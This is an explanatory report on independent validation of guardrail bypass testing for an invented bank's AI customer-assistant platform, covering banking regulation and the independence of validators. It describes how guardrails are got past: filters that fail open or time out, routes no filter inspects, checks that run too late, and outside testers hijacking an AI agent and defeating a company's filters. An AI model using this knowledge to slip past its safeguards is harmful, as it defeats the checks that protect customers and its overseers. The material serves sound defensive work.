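# Independent validation of guardrail bypass testing before an AI platform goes into production

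## AI platforms, guardrails and the decision to approve

Independent validation is testing and judgement by people who did not build a system and do not gain from its approval. An AI platform is the shared service through which an organisation's applications reach one or more AI models. Its guardrails are controls, each meant to stop a defined kind of input, output or action. Before the platform goes live, validators try to get forbidden material past the guardrails. They count each success as a bypass and report how often bypasses occur.

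An organisation can apply a zero-success rule to guardrail bypass testing, so that a single confirmed bypass in a critical category blocks approval. A category is critical if the organisation has decided not to accept the harm that even one failure could cause. The rule rests on assumptions about what the tests measure, what the platform does with a request and who can refuse approval. Much of the institutional practice of independent validation comes from banking, where supervisors expect someone other than the developer to check a model.

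### The path of one request

The rest of this report uses an invented bank as its example, and its testers' findings are also invented. The bank runs a platform for its customer assistants, the chat programs in its app and on its website. Real banks are moving in this direction. Crosman (2026), in *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*, reported that the Cincinnati bank had launched an aid that helps customers reach what they need in fewer steps.

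Suppose a customer opens the invented bank's app and asks the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill from a savings account. The app, which already knows who the customer is, adds its standing instructions to the message and passes both to the platform's gateway. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) defines an AI gateway as middleware that sits between an application and the model provider and handles routing, limits, logging and caching (storing answers for reuse). It also recommends that the user's identity determine which tools the system can use, even for an ordinary company chatbot. The invented bank attaches the customer's identity at the gateway, so every later stage can look up which accounts belong to the customer.

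Next, the input filter inspects the message before the model receives it. If the filter blocks the message, the customer gets a fixed refusal and the model never runs. Otherwise the model generates a response, and its training may lead it to decline some requests that the filter let through.

To pay a bill, the model proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. Here the request goes to the payment system and gives a payee, an amount and an account. A permission check determines whether the assistant may make that call for that customer. The payment system then returns a result to the model, and a filter may inspect this too, because text from a tool can contain instructions planted by an outsider. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry service lists four points where guardrails can inspect an AI agent's work: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response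 and the final output. At the time of writing, the two tool checks were still preview features. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, a guide for software developers, describes checks that can remove sensitive details, ask for another try or hold a tool call until someone approves it, as well as allow or block.

Last, the output filter inspects the answer before the customer receives it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes this filter as the final enforcement point, able to block a response even when an attack has already influenced the agent. The filter can block harmful text, but it does little to stop a harmful payment, because the payment has already been made by the time the filter inspects the message confirming it. Only the permission check can prevent that harm, so a validator who examined only what the assistant writes would be testing the wrong control for payments.

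*PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes a program called Guard that requests pass through on the way to the model and responses pass through on the way back. If a response fails a check, Guard can send a preset text instead, or ask for a repaired version and check it before releasing it. This suits answers that are delivered whole. Many assistants display words as the model produces them, so correcting an answer partway through would require an app that can remove text already on the screen.

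### What guardrails inspect and how they err

Here, "guardrail" means only a control that acts on a particular input, output or action. Some of the banking literature uses the word more broadly. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which ten banks and several partners helped to write, also counts staff training and governance committees as guardrails. For filters, which are guardrails in the narrower sense, the handbook usefully distinguishes three mechanisms, namely fixed rules, scoring models, and a second AI model that checks the first.

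Fixed rules match particular phrases or patterns and respond the same way every time. A rule for account numbers will catch them reliably, but it will miss a customer's finances described in ordinary prose, and unless it also checks ownership, it will block customers from seeing their own numbers. Scoring models, or classifiers, estimate how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, so they can catch wording that nobody listed in advance, but their errors are harder to predict. A second language model can compare a text with written criteria and take context into account, but it adds delay and cost, and cleverly worded input may mislead it too, since it is also a language model.

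*Persona Guardrail* compares four architectures for these checks and chooses a language model as the classifier, using the same one for inputs and outputs because that is simpler to maintain. However, the classifier may misjudge the same wording in both places, so the two checks may offer less protection than two independent filters would.

Filters also differ in how much they inspect at once. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails for language models (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes checks on single words or fragments, on whole messages and on whole conversations. A filter that checks one message at a time can pass ten messages that each look harmless but add up to something forbidden. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* therefore recommends that regulated institutions use a monitor that follows a conversation for signs of escalation and can call in a person.

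Permission checks are more exact than any of these, since "has this customer confirmed this payment?" has a definite answer. They tend to fail because they are misconfigured. In Microsoft's service, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail has no control at the tool-call stage, nothing scans the tool calls, even if the model's guardrail has such a control. Harmful content can then pass without the attacker using any bypass technique.

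Every guardrail can miss something it should block or block something legitimate. In filters that produce a score, the threshold for blocking controls both errors. Krantz and Jonker (2025) write in *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer, that a lower threshold catches more problems but flags more safe content, while a higher one reduces false alarms but lets some risks through.

A guardrail can block many safe prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports results for a filter called Jev on XSTest, a test set of safe and unsafe prompts. In one configuration, the filter blocked 181 of the unsafe prompts and 24 of the safe ones at input. The model behind the filter refused only three more safe prompts, so the filter caused most of the wrong blocks. Wrong blocks also have to be counted carefully. In the baseline run, a keyword detector recorded three refusals of safe prompts,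 but one was a normal answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

Jev's design blocks high-scoring prompts at once and reviews the model's answer only if the prompt scored in a middle range. If a harmful prompt scores below that range, it isn't blocked and the model's answer isn't reviewed either.

Adjusting a filter's threshold will not fix an error that depends on facts outside the text. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a system can reveal one user's information to another, or give plausible but inaccurate financial guidance, without using a banned word. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI risk company, and have an interest in persuading readers that filters fall short, but they are right on this point. The sentence "your balance is 2,310" is harmless or a serious breach depending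 on who is reading it, and a filter without access to the customer's identity cannot tell which.

### The invented bank's five categories

The bank has sorted what its guardrails must stop into five categories and declared three of them critical. That choice is taken as given here, because how an organisation should make it is a separate question.

| Category | Critical | Example of a missed block | Example of a wrong block |
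|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Yes | The assistant gives a customer the balance of someone with a similar name | A customer cannot see their own statement |
| Payments without confirmation | Yes | Money leaves an account before the customer has confirmed payee and amount | A payment that the customer has confirmed does not go through |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Yes | A customer in debt and despair receives a reply that encourages self-harm | A widow who mentions her husband's suicide cannot get help with closing his account |
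| Unlicensed investment advice | No | The assistant tells a customer to move savings into a particular fund | The assistant refuses to explain what a fund is |
| Abusive language | No | The assistant insults a customer | The filter rejects a complaint because it quotes an insult |

The wrong blocks in the last column also matter for approval. A platform that refused every request would have no missed blocks but would be useless to the bank's customers, so a low number of bypasses means little without a count of the legitimate requests the guardrails blocked.

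Each category also depends on a different part of the request path. Abusive language is mainly a matter for the output filter, and payments for the permission check. Disclosure can happen in several places, including outside the model. For example, a faulty cache could serve one customer's stored answer to another even if the model made no mistake. Validators therefore have to test the assembled platform, since a test of the model alone would not reach the cache.

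The payment category has a close parallel in practice. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks restricted AI agents that customers bring from outside in October 2026. Those agents can see accounts but cannot move money on their own. The invented bank's own assistant may move money if the customer confirms, so the bank relies heavily on that confirmation.

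### Who decides, and what approval permits

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It gives each model an owner, who coordinates its development, deployment and monitoring, and a developer, who designs and documents it. A reviewer examines whether the model is sound and performs well, then reports findings and a recommendation. The approver, often a committee, has the authority to permit the model's use. Users are the people or units who rely on its outputs.

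In the hypothetical bank, the head of digital banking owns the platform and an engineering team builds it. A validation team in the risk department reviews it, and a model risk committee signs the approval. OSFI allows the owner to also be the developer or user, but it wants the review to be independent of development.

The bank buys access to the model at the centre of its platform from an outside company, but its own engineers chose the filters, set the thresholds and wrote the permission rules. Some regulators hold banks responsible for the outside company's work as well. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 under which financial institutions answer for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The guidelines apply to all AI technologies and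 take effect a year after their issue, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

US supervisors have so far left more open. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), notes in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance is not enforceable and that a request for information on banks' use of AI is to follow. A US bank that validates a chat assistant is therefore borrowing a procedure written for credit scores and similar models. It still borrows some useful distinctions, because people often confuse four activities:

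- Developer testing is the builders' own check that the platform performs as they intended.
- Red teaming is deliberate attack, in which testers try to provoke the behaviour that the guardrails should prevent.
- Validation is a reasoned judgement on whether the platform works as expected for its intended use, and within what limits.
- Audit examines whether the bank's whole process is rigorous and whether staff follow it, generally without repeating the validation.

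Validation teams use red teaming methods to test whether guardrails can be bypassed. Burt and colleagues caution that red teaming concentrates on malicious input and so misses most of the risks in typical use. A validator who only attacks the platform would also learn nothing about the wrong blocks in the table above.

Approval allows the platform to go into production, where real customers use it and its actions take effect. A pilot with two hundred real customers counts as production because any of them could lose money or privacy, but a rehearsal with made-up accounts does not. The Federal Reserve says validation generally comes before a model's first use, but it accepts that an urgent business need may require using the model first, with limits on use or closer monitoring until validation is complete. The invented bank allows no such exception for this platform.

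OSFI gives the approver similar discretion. The approver confirms the model's risk rating and judges whether the model suits production, given its intended use. A model with known weaknesses can still be approved if other safeguards compensate for them or if those responsible justify its use. The zero-success rule removes that discretion in the invented bank's three critical categories, where the committee must refuse approval after one confirmed bypass, however good the justification. For investment advice and abusive language, the committee can still approve the platform with a known weakness if it records the reason and adds a safeguard, such as closer monitoring for the first few months.

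## What makes a validation independent

The zero-success rule fails if validators miss a bypass or if someone talks them out of confirming it. Independence guards against both, but it requires more than a separate department. A validation team with its own offices and budget might still run only the tests the engineers suggested, on a version they prepared specially for the validation.

Independence can be split into five parts: who the validators report to, who chooses the tests, what access the validators have to the system, who grades the results, and whether the validators can refuse approval. A validation can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

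### The five parts

The reporting line matters because it determines who sets the validators' pay and promotion. The invented bank's head of digital banking wants to launch the assistant before the end of the year, and so should have no say over the validators' bonuses. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) suggests tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their work and to how critical and unbiased it is. According to the guidance, separate reporting lines may support independence, but independence should be judged by actions and outcomes.

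Validators also need to choose their own tests. The engineers tested for the attacks they thought of and have probably fixed whatever they found. Validators should also keep their inputs secret from the engineers, who could otherwise adjust a filter to block those particular prompts without making it any safer against others. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes evaluations in which the AI developer never sees the test prompts. It also reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps prompts in reserve for its AILuminate benchmark so that it can rotate them.

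At the hypothetical bank, the validators' prompts are most likely to leak through the gateway, which logs every request. Engineers who can read those logs will have the prompts by the end of the first afternoon. The validators therefore need either a log that the engineers cannot open or new prompts for each round.

Validators need access to the platform as customers will use it, with the same filters, thresholds, tools and permissions. At the invented bank, they also need test accounts holding made-up money, and the payment system's records. Suppose a tester gets the assistant to pay a bill without confirmation, and the output filter then replaces the assistant's message with a fixed refusal. Anyone watching only the chat window would think the guardrails had blocked the payment, although it has gone through. AVERI was set up in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI developers. Its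 founding framework defines four levels of assurance and, as MINT Research reports, ties an audit's credibility to the depth of the auditors' access.

Grading means deciding whether a response was a bypass. If the engineers do the grading, they can turn a failure into a pass by reclassifying it. An engineer might argue that showing a balance to the wrong customer was harmless because the two customers are married. The engineers should be free to supply facts, such as that the couple hold the account jointly, which would mean no breach occurred. The validators should make the decision, using a definition they fixed before the test.

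The invented bank's validators can block a platform by confirming a bypass in a critical category, because the committee must then refuse approval. A sponsor who can't get an exception from the committee has a strong reason to persuade the validators that the bypass wasn't real, so the validators most need protection from pressure when they grade the test results.

The 2011 guidance called for validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. It also treated a record of models the bank changed because of validation as a sign of influence. If a team has reviewed dozens of systems and never prompted a change, the systems may have been well built, but the bank should check whether anyone acts on the team's findings.

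### Hard cases

Suppose the invented bank's engineers hand over the 400 prompts from their own tests, and the validators rerun them and also find no bypasses. The rerun could reveal that the engineers tested an older version or left failures out of their report. But the validators chose none of the prompts, so the tests still omit any attack the engineers didn't think of. In 2011, the US agencies accepted that developers and users sometimes do validation work most effectively, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and does additional work. By that standard, the rerun checks the engineers' report but doesn't count as validation of the platform.

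The company that supplies the invented bank's model might offer a certificate showing that an outside laboratory tested it. Even if the laboratory chose its own tests and had no stake in the result, it tested the model without the bank's cache, filters and payment permissions, so the certificate cannot show whether one customer can access another's balance.

The Federal Reserve considers validating vendor products, whether internally or through outside parties, an important part of managing model risk, even though vendors may withhold code and data. If a bank has customised a vendor's model, it should also document, justify and evaluate the changes. The laboratory's certificate can still save effort because if the laboratory tested thoroughly for abusive language, for example, the bank's validators can spend more time on payments.

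A consultant who is paid only if the committee approves the platform has a financial reason to overlook a bypass, even if the consultant is skilled, chooses every test and has full access. The 2011 guidance ruled this out through the general principle that validators should have no stake in whether a model passes. A fixed fee, due when the consultant delivers the report, removes the direct incentive. A weaker one remains if the head of digital banking hires the consultant, who may hope for another contract next year, so the risk department should do the hiring.

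A bonus for each bypass would create the opposite bias, and under a zero-success rule one doubtful finding could block a sound platform. But this bias is easier to correct, because other people can try to reproduce a reported bypass but can't check one that the consultant chose not to look for.

The last case involves no conflict of interest. Many testers use an AI model to judge responses, and the judge may be built on the same model as the assistant it grades. If that model fails to detect that a reply encourages self-harm, it may produce the reply as the assistant and pass it as the judge. The usual definition of independence concerns people and their interests, so it would not cover this problem. Grading therefore also needs independence of error, which validators can improve by using a judge from a different model family and having people check a sample of its decisions. For payments,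 validators can often check the payment records to see whether money moved, instead of using a judge.

### Effective challenge in US guidance

In their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, US banking supervisors used "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis by objective and informed people who can spot a model's limitations and get the model changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in its covering letter that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

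Incentives correspond to the reporting line and pay, and influence corresponds to the power to refuse. Validation needs competence just as much as independence, though the two are separate. A tester with no stake in the outcome will still report zero bypasses if they don't know how to attack a chat assistant.

The Federal Reserve and OCC were wary of relying on a model's users to challenge it. They noted that users are less likely to question a result that favours them, and that they concentrate on whatever affects their own performance figures. The same would be true of the invented bank's digital banking staff. They would soon hear about legitimate payments that the assistant blocked, because customers complain, but a customer who had found a way to see other people's balances would have no reason to report it.

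Under the 2011 guidance, if validation revealed significant deficiencies, a bank was to forbid the model's use, or permit it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. This is the closest the US guidance comes to a zero-success rule, but the agencies left each bank to judge severity and set no numerical threshold.

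On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this text with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also rescinded its handbook on model risk and its older guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and the people who provide it now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change.

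Other passages became softer. The 2026 guidance drops the sentence about validators having no stake in the result and instead lists conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between development and validation groups, among the matters that clearly defined roles should address. It also omits the instruction to reject severely deficient models. When a model performs badly, a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it.

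The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is rather than on organisational structure. This is reasonable, since a separate department can do poor work, but a bank in a hurry could cite it to justify letting validators report to the project's sponsor.

SR 26-2 covers only part of the invented bank's platform. It probably covers a scoring filter that is neither generative nor agentic, because the filter applies statistical methods to turn text into a numerical estimate. It doesn't cover the language model at the centre, because it leaves out generative and agentic AI. It also doesn't cover the permission check on payments, because its definition of a model excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers could therefore test one filter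 closely and ignore the control that stops unauthorised payments. The agencies partly anticipated this, and wrote that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for any tool that the guidance does not cover.

The guidance is not enforceable, but supervisors may still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. In *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), CRA, a consultancy that advises banks, describes the change as a shift to governance based on materiality, meaning how much a model matters to the business. Managers get more discretion, but CRA expects them to be able to defend how they use it, including how they ensure effective challenge for higher-risk uses.

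The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask a bank what its effective challenge is for generative AI, whatever the guidance leaves out. It also cites Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal audit as controls that existed on paper but were not designed to challenge anyone.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap for its own examiners with Bulletin 2026-54, titled *Super Intelligence*, the US administration's current term for AI in general. The bulletin's framework has sixteen components, including testing, third-party risk, and internal audit and independent challenge.

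The OCC treats independence as a matter of degree. Uses with higher consequences "may warrant" more independent validation and tighter limits on what the AI can do alone. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how material the use is. It also notes that monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause material harm. Covering rare events is right for critical categories, because an average can hide a single serious failure.

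The framework does not require banks to do any of this. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks can still use the framework to learn what an examiner might ask.

### Other jurisdictions

Singapore's guidelines are broader than SR 26-2 because they cover all AI, and they take effect in stages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and the controls over the AI life cycle start in October 2028. A bank could therefore launch an assistant in early 2028, before the life-cycle controls apply. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs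 further guidance, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

MAS asks for clear accountability and measures proportionate to risk, and Xinhua reports that firms may tailor their approach to their risk profiles. A Singaporean bank can therefore require that every attempt to bypass its payment guardrails fails, and set a more lenient rule for abusive language.

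In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks' use of models under its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, and independent validation is one of its five principles. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that writes text. SR 26-2 would exclude that language model because it is generative AI, and arguably also because its output is not a quantitative estimate.

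The EU's AI Act classifies systems by use. It lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not answering bank customers' questions, so the invented bank's assistant would mainly have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Even for credit scoring, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, so that duty falls on the bank's supplier.

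The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, also concerns suppliers. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them, so the auditors' independence will depend on who picks the tests and who can publish a bad result. A bank that buys a model from one of the six may eventually receive a better certificate, but it will have the same limits as any vendor's certificate.

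None of the US, UK or EU texts prescribes a bypass rate or a zero-success rule, and published accounts of the Singapore guidelines mention neither. A bank that adopts a zero-success rule is setting its own policy and cannot present it to its engineers as a regulatory requirement.

### What outside testers have found

The best-documented cases come from AI developers rather than banks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic shared access to their systems with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies published accounts that September.

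CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and act for its user, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the attack relied on both ordinary software flaws and a weakness in the AI, a bank that leaves software security to one team and the assistant's behaviour to another could miss a similar one.

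The UK institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic let both institutes test early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models, and the testers got past the filters in several ways. One method worked across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards, because blocking only that method would have left the underlying weakness in place.

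These cases show that capable developers with large safety teams can miss serious weaknesses that outsiders then find, but not how often this happens. The companies wrote the accounts themselves after fixing the problems, and nobody compared in-house and outside teams given the same system and the same number of hours. Some of the findings may also be due to a second look by skilled people, whoever employed them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its varied outside testing. That ranking reflects reviewers' opinion of good practice and isn't evidence of how many weaknesses outsiders catch.

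The government testers also had far more access than ordinary users. OpenAI gave the UK institute non-public details of its safeguards and let it test with some of them switched off, which makes it easier to find out which safeguard is blocking an attack. The results therefore support outside testing with deep access, but they are little evidence of what a consultant could find in a week with a customer login.

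### The case against, and a reply

Many bankers regard validation as an obstacle. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net commentary, reports that most banks skipped it for Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants by classing them as productivity tools. The head of AI at one large global bank told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that powers these assistants. Traditional validation examines a model's theory and compares its past predictions with what happened, which is hard to do with a system that may answer the same question differently each time.

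Bank of America and Goldman Sachs disagreed and were already validating generative AI by default before the rules changed. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense but wants banks to validate both the generative system and the applications built on it before deployment. Sharma bases the proposal on tests whose results remain confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well it worked. Sharma also warns that validating generative AI cannot be exhaustive and needs support from other controls, above all human review.

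The objection is weaker against bypass testing than against validation in general. A validator does not need to understand how the invented bank's model works to establish that it paid a bill without confirmation. The validator has to repeat attempts because answers vary, which makes the test longer, but each result still shows what the platform did.

A more serious problem with independence is that outsiders know less about the system. The engineers know which filter they added in a hurry and which permission they copied from an older system. An outsider may take days to find this out, or may never do so. The 2011 guidance called a model's developer an important source of information, but not one that validators can treat as objective or rely on alone. However, validators who start with a briefing from the engineers may adopt the engineers' assumptions about where the danger lies.

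Dividing the work into two rounds can limit this. The invented bank's validators could first attack the platform with only the information that a determined customer would have, then read the design documents, interview the engineers and attack again. If the validators find new bypasses in the second round, the bank learns how much inside knowledge an attacker would need. The engineers can also propose tests, as long as the validators remain free to add others.

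Cost is a reasonable objection to independent validation. Testers need salaries, test accounts and time, and a delayed launch also deprives customers of any help the assistant would have given them in the meantime. But protecting secrets during a test need not add much computing time. In one confidential biosecurity benchmark that MINT Research describes, the secure computation took just over a minute, although preparing such a test takes longer.

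A bank can also concentrate its spending where a failure would do the most harm. The invented bank pays for all five parts of independence in its three critical categories. For investment advice and abusive language, the validators review the engineers' tests and add a smaller set of new ones.

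## What counts as a bypass

A bypass occurs when an input, output or action gets past a guardrail that should have blocked it. A harmful completion occurs when the platform then delivers the answer or action that the category forbids. Suppose a tester at the invented bank asks the assistant for a neighbour's balance in wording that the input filter does not detect. The tester has bypassed the filter once the request reaches the model. If the model declines to answer, there is no harmful completion.

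Wang and colleagues measured the two events separately when they tested guardrails on an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail allows. Their attack success rate is the share that the guardrail allows and that also draw a harmful response from the model. When Llama Guard, a filter built from a language model, inspected inputs, it allowed 70.4% of attacks on average, but only 22.7% succeeded. With no guardrail at all, 23.7% succeeded, because the model refused most attacks on its own. The filter therefore lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, though someone who saw only the 22.7% figure might think it had stopped more than three quarters of the attacks.

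The gap was especially wide for harmful requests in Bengali. Llama Guard allowed 95.2% of them, and 4.4% succeeded, the same share as without the filter. A bank using this combination would look safe in Bengali until it switched to a less cautious model.

When Llama Guard inspected outputs instead, its pass rate and the attack success rate were identical, at 22.5%. Wang and colleagues count a pass by an output filter only if the filter misses harmful content in the response, so attacks that the model refuses lower the filter's pass rate. Comparing the pass rates of input and output filters is therefore misleading. Another filter, GuardReasoner, allowed 28.0% of attacks at input and 14.1% at output, but slightly fewer attacks succeeded with the input version (13.5% against 14.1%).

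Validators therefore need to record both bypasses and harmful completions for every attempt, because bypasses show how well the guardrail works and harmful completions show what reaches the customer. Validators also need a written statement of what each guardrail should block. The invented bank's input filter should block requests for other people's data, but not "pay my electricity bill". If that payment goes through unconfirmed, only the permission check has been bypassed, because it is the guardrail meant to block unconfirmed payments.

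### Three ways past a guardrail

A guardrail can inspect an input and wrongly allow it, which is the kind of error most guardrail research measures. This error is more likely when customers write in ways that the filter's makers did not plan for. An older version of Microsoft's documentation lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. A filter can also recognise forbidden content and still allow it if it is set to label content without blocking it, a setting Microsoft makes available to approved customers.

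A request can also take a route that no guardrail inspects. Microsoft's guardrails do not cover audio models, or agents that developers built outside its agent service. If the invented bank added voice messages, its validators would have to check that the transcript passes through the input filter before it reaches the model. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, output guardrails run only on the last agent in a workflow. If an earlier agent could email the customer, no output guardrail would check that email.

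Unguarded routes can be hard to notice because the guardrail works elsewhere. A developer on Microsoft's support forum reported that a custom filter worked in the test interface but not when an agent called the same model. Varshney (2025), a forum moderator, suggested that the older agent service might not apply the filter consistently. A validator who used only the test interface would have recorded the filter as working and missed the failure that customers would encounter through the agent.

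Finally, the guardrail can crash or time out while the platform keeps processing requests. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that requests still complete without filtering if the filtering system is down or too slow. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message in one of its fields shows that the filter did not run. An application that never reads that field will treat the unfiltered answer as filtered.

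A correct guardrail decision that comes too late also counts as a bypass. OpenAI's developer guide distinguishes blocking guardrails, which finish before the agent starts, from parallel ones, which run alongside it. It recommends parallel guardrails when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. But with a parallel guardrail, the agent may complete a payment before the guardrail flags it.

| Way past the guardrail | Example at the invented bank | What the log shows | How validators can test for it |
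|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | The input filter rates a request for a neighbour's balance as harmless | The filter ran and allowed the request | Submit inputs that the filter should block |
| Unguarded route | The cache sends a stored answer straight to the app | No entry from the output filter | Trace requests along every route that customers can use |
| Failed check | The filter times out and the gateway sends the request on | An error or missing verdict, then a call to the model | Stop or slow the filter in a rehearsal |

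### Complete mediation

Unguarded routes break complete mediation, one of eight design principles for protecting shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The principle is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They applied it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For the invented bank, this includes the hour when its usual model is unavailable and the gateway sends requests to a backup.

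Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because a person's authority can change. The bank's cache has this weakness. If a husband comes off a joint account on Monday, an answer stored on Sunday could still show him the balance on Tuesday.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. The bank's permission check works this way, allowing a payment only if it finds the customer's confirmation. If the check breaks, payments stop and customers complain within minutes. A content filter does the opposite, allowing a message unless it finds a reason to block it. If the filter breaks, messages may flow as usual and customers have no reason to complain. As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, a mistake that allows access may go unnoticed in normal use.

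The bank should decide for each category whether to let traffic continue when a filter fails, instead of inheriting its supplier's default. A customer in despair who gets only an error message may be worse off than one who gets an unfiltered reply, since most unfiltered replies would be harmless. The bank can avoid both by sending a fixed message with a helpline number and offering to connect the customer to a member of staff. For abusive language, a few minutes without a filter may be acceptable to keep the service running, and Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

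Testing a filter on its own cannot reveal an unguarded route or a failed check, because every prompt in such a test reaches the filter and gets a verdict. On the assembled platform, validators can list the routes a request might take, including the app, the website, the cache, automatic retries, handovers between agents and the backup model. Engineers can set the filter to always block a harmless test phrase, which the validators then send along each route. If the phrase reaches the model, the filter is missing from that route. Validators can then stop, slow and restart each guardrail in a rehearsal to see whether requests still go through.

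One bypass found by deliberately shutting down the filter is usually enough to establish the flaw, because the result depends on how the engineers built the platform and not on lucky wording in a prompt. It is harder to estimate how many customers the flaw would affect, because that depends on how often the filter fails in production, which a deliberate shutdown cannot measure.

### What the logs can establish

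The chat window does not show whether a guardrail or the model refused a request. Wang and colleagues describe guardrails that replace a blocked response with a short apology, which looks much like a refusal by the model. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's forum, answered a customer who had switched off the content filters but was still getting refusals, which Jha thought probably came from the model itself. A validator who counts every refusal as a successful block would wrongly attribute some of the model's refusals to the filter.

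Validators need a log that follows each request from the gateway to the customer under one identifier. Each guardrail should record that it ran, its settings, its result and the time. The gateway should record whether it then sent the request on, and the app should record the text it displayed.

Some suppliers' records already distinguish a clean result from a missing one. Google Cloud's format has one field for whether any filter found a match and another for whether all, some or none of the filters ran. If only some ran, "no match" could mean that the relevant filter never inspected the text. OpenAI's guardrail library also separates a guardrail's own errors from safety violations, and developers can choose to have those errors raise an exception.

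Logs record what got past a guardrail, but the category's written definition determines whether the guardrail should have blocked it. Once the validators have settled what the guardrail should block, they can count bypasses without grading any responses. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reported block rates first in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, for which they attacked seven safeguards around an open model.

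Validators can check the bank's records to see whether money moved in a payment test, and they can identify a disclosure by comparing the assistant's answer with the balances in the test accounts. Harmful completions need a person or an automated grader to judge them, because whether a reply encourages self-harm, for example, depends on its meaning.

### Disputed results

Suppose a request for encouragement to self-harm passes the input filter, but the model refuses it and suggests a helpline. The validators should record a bypass but no harmful completion, even if the engineers say the platform worked, because the filter failed to block a request that the bank installed it to block. The model might also answer differently next time, or after its supplier updates it. Whether the refusal should lift the block on approval is a separate question.

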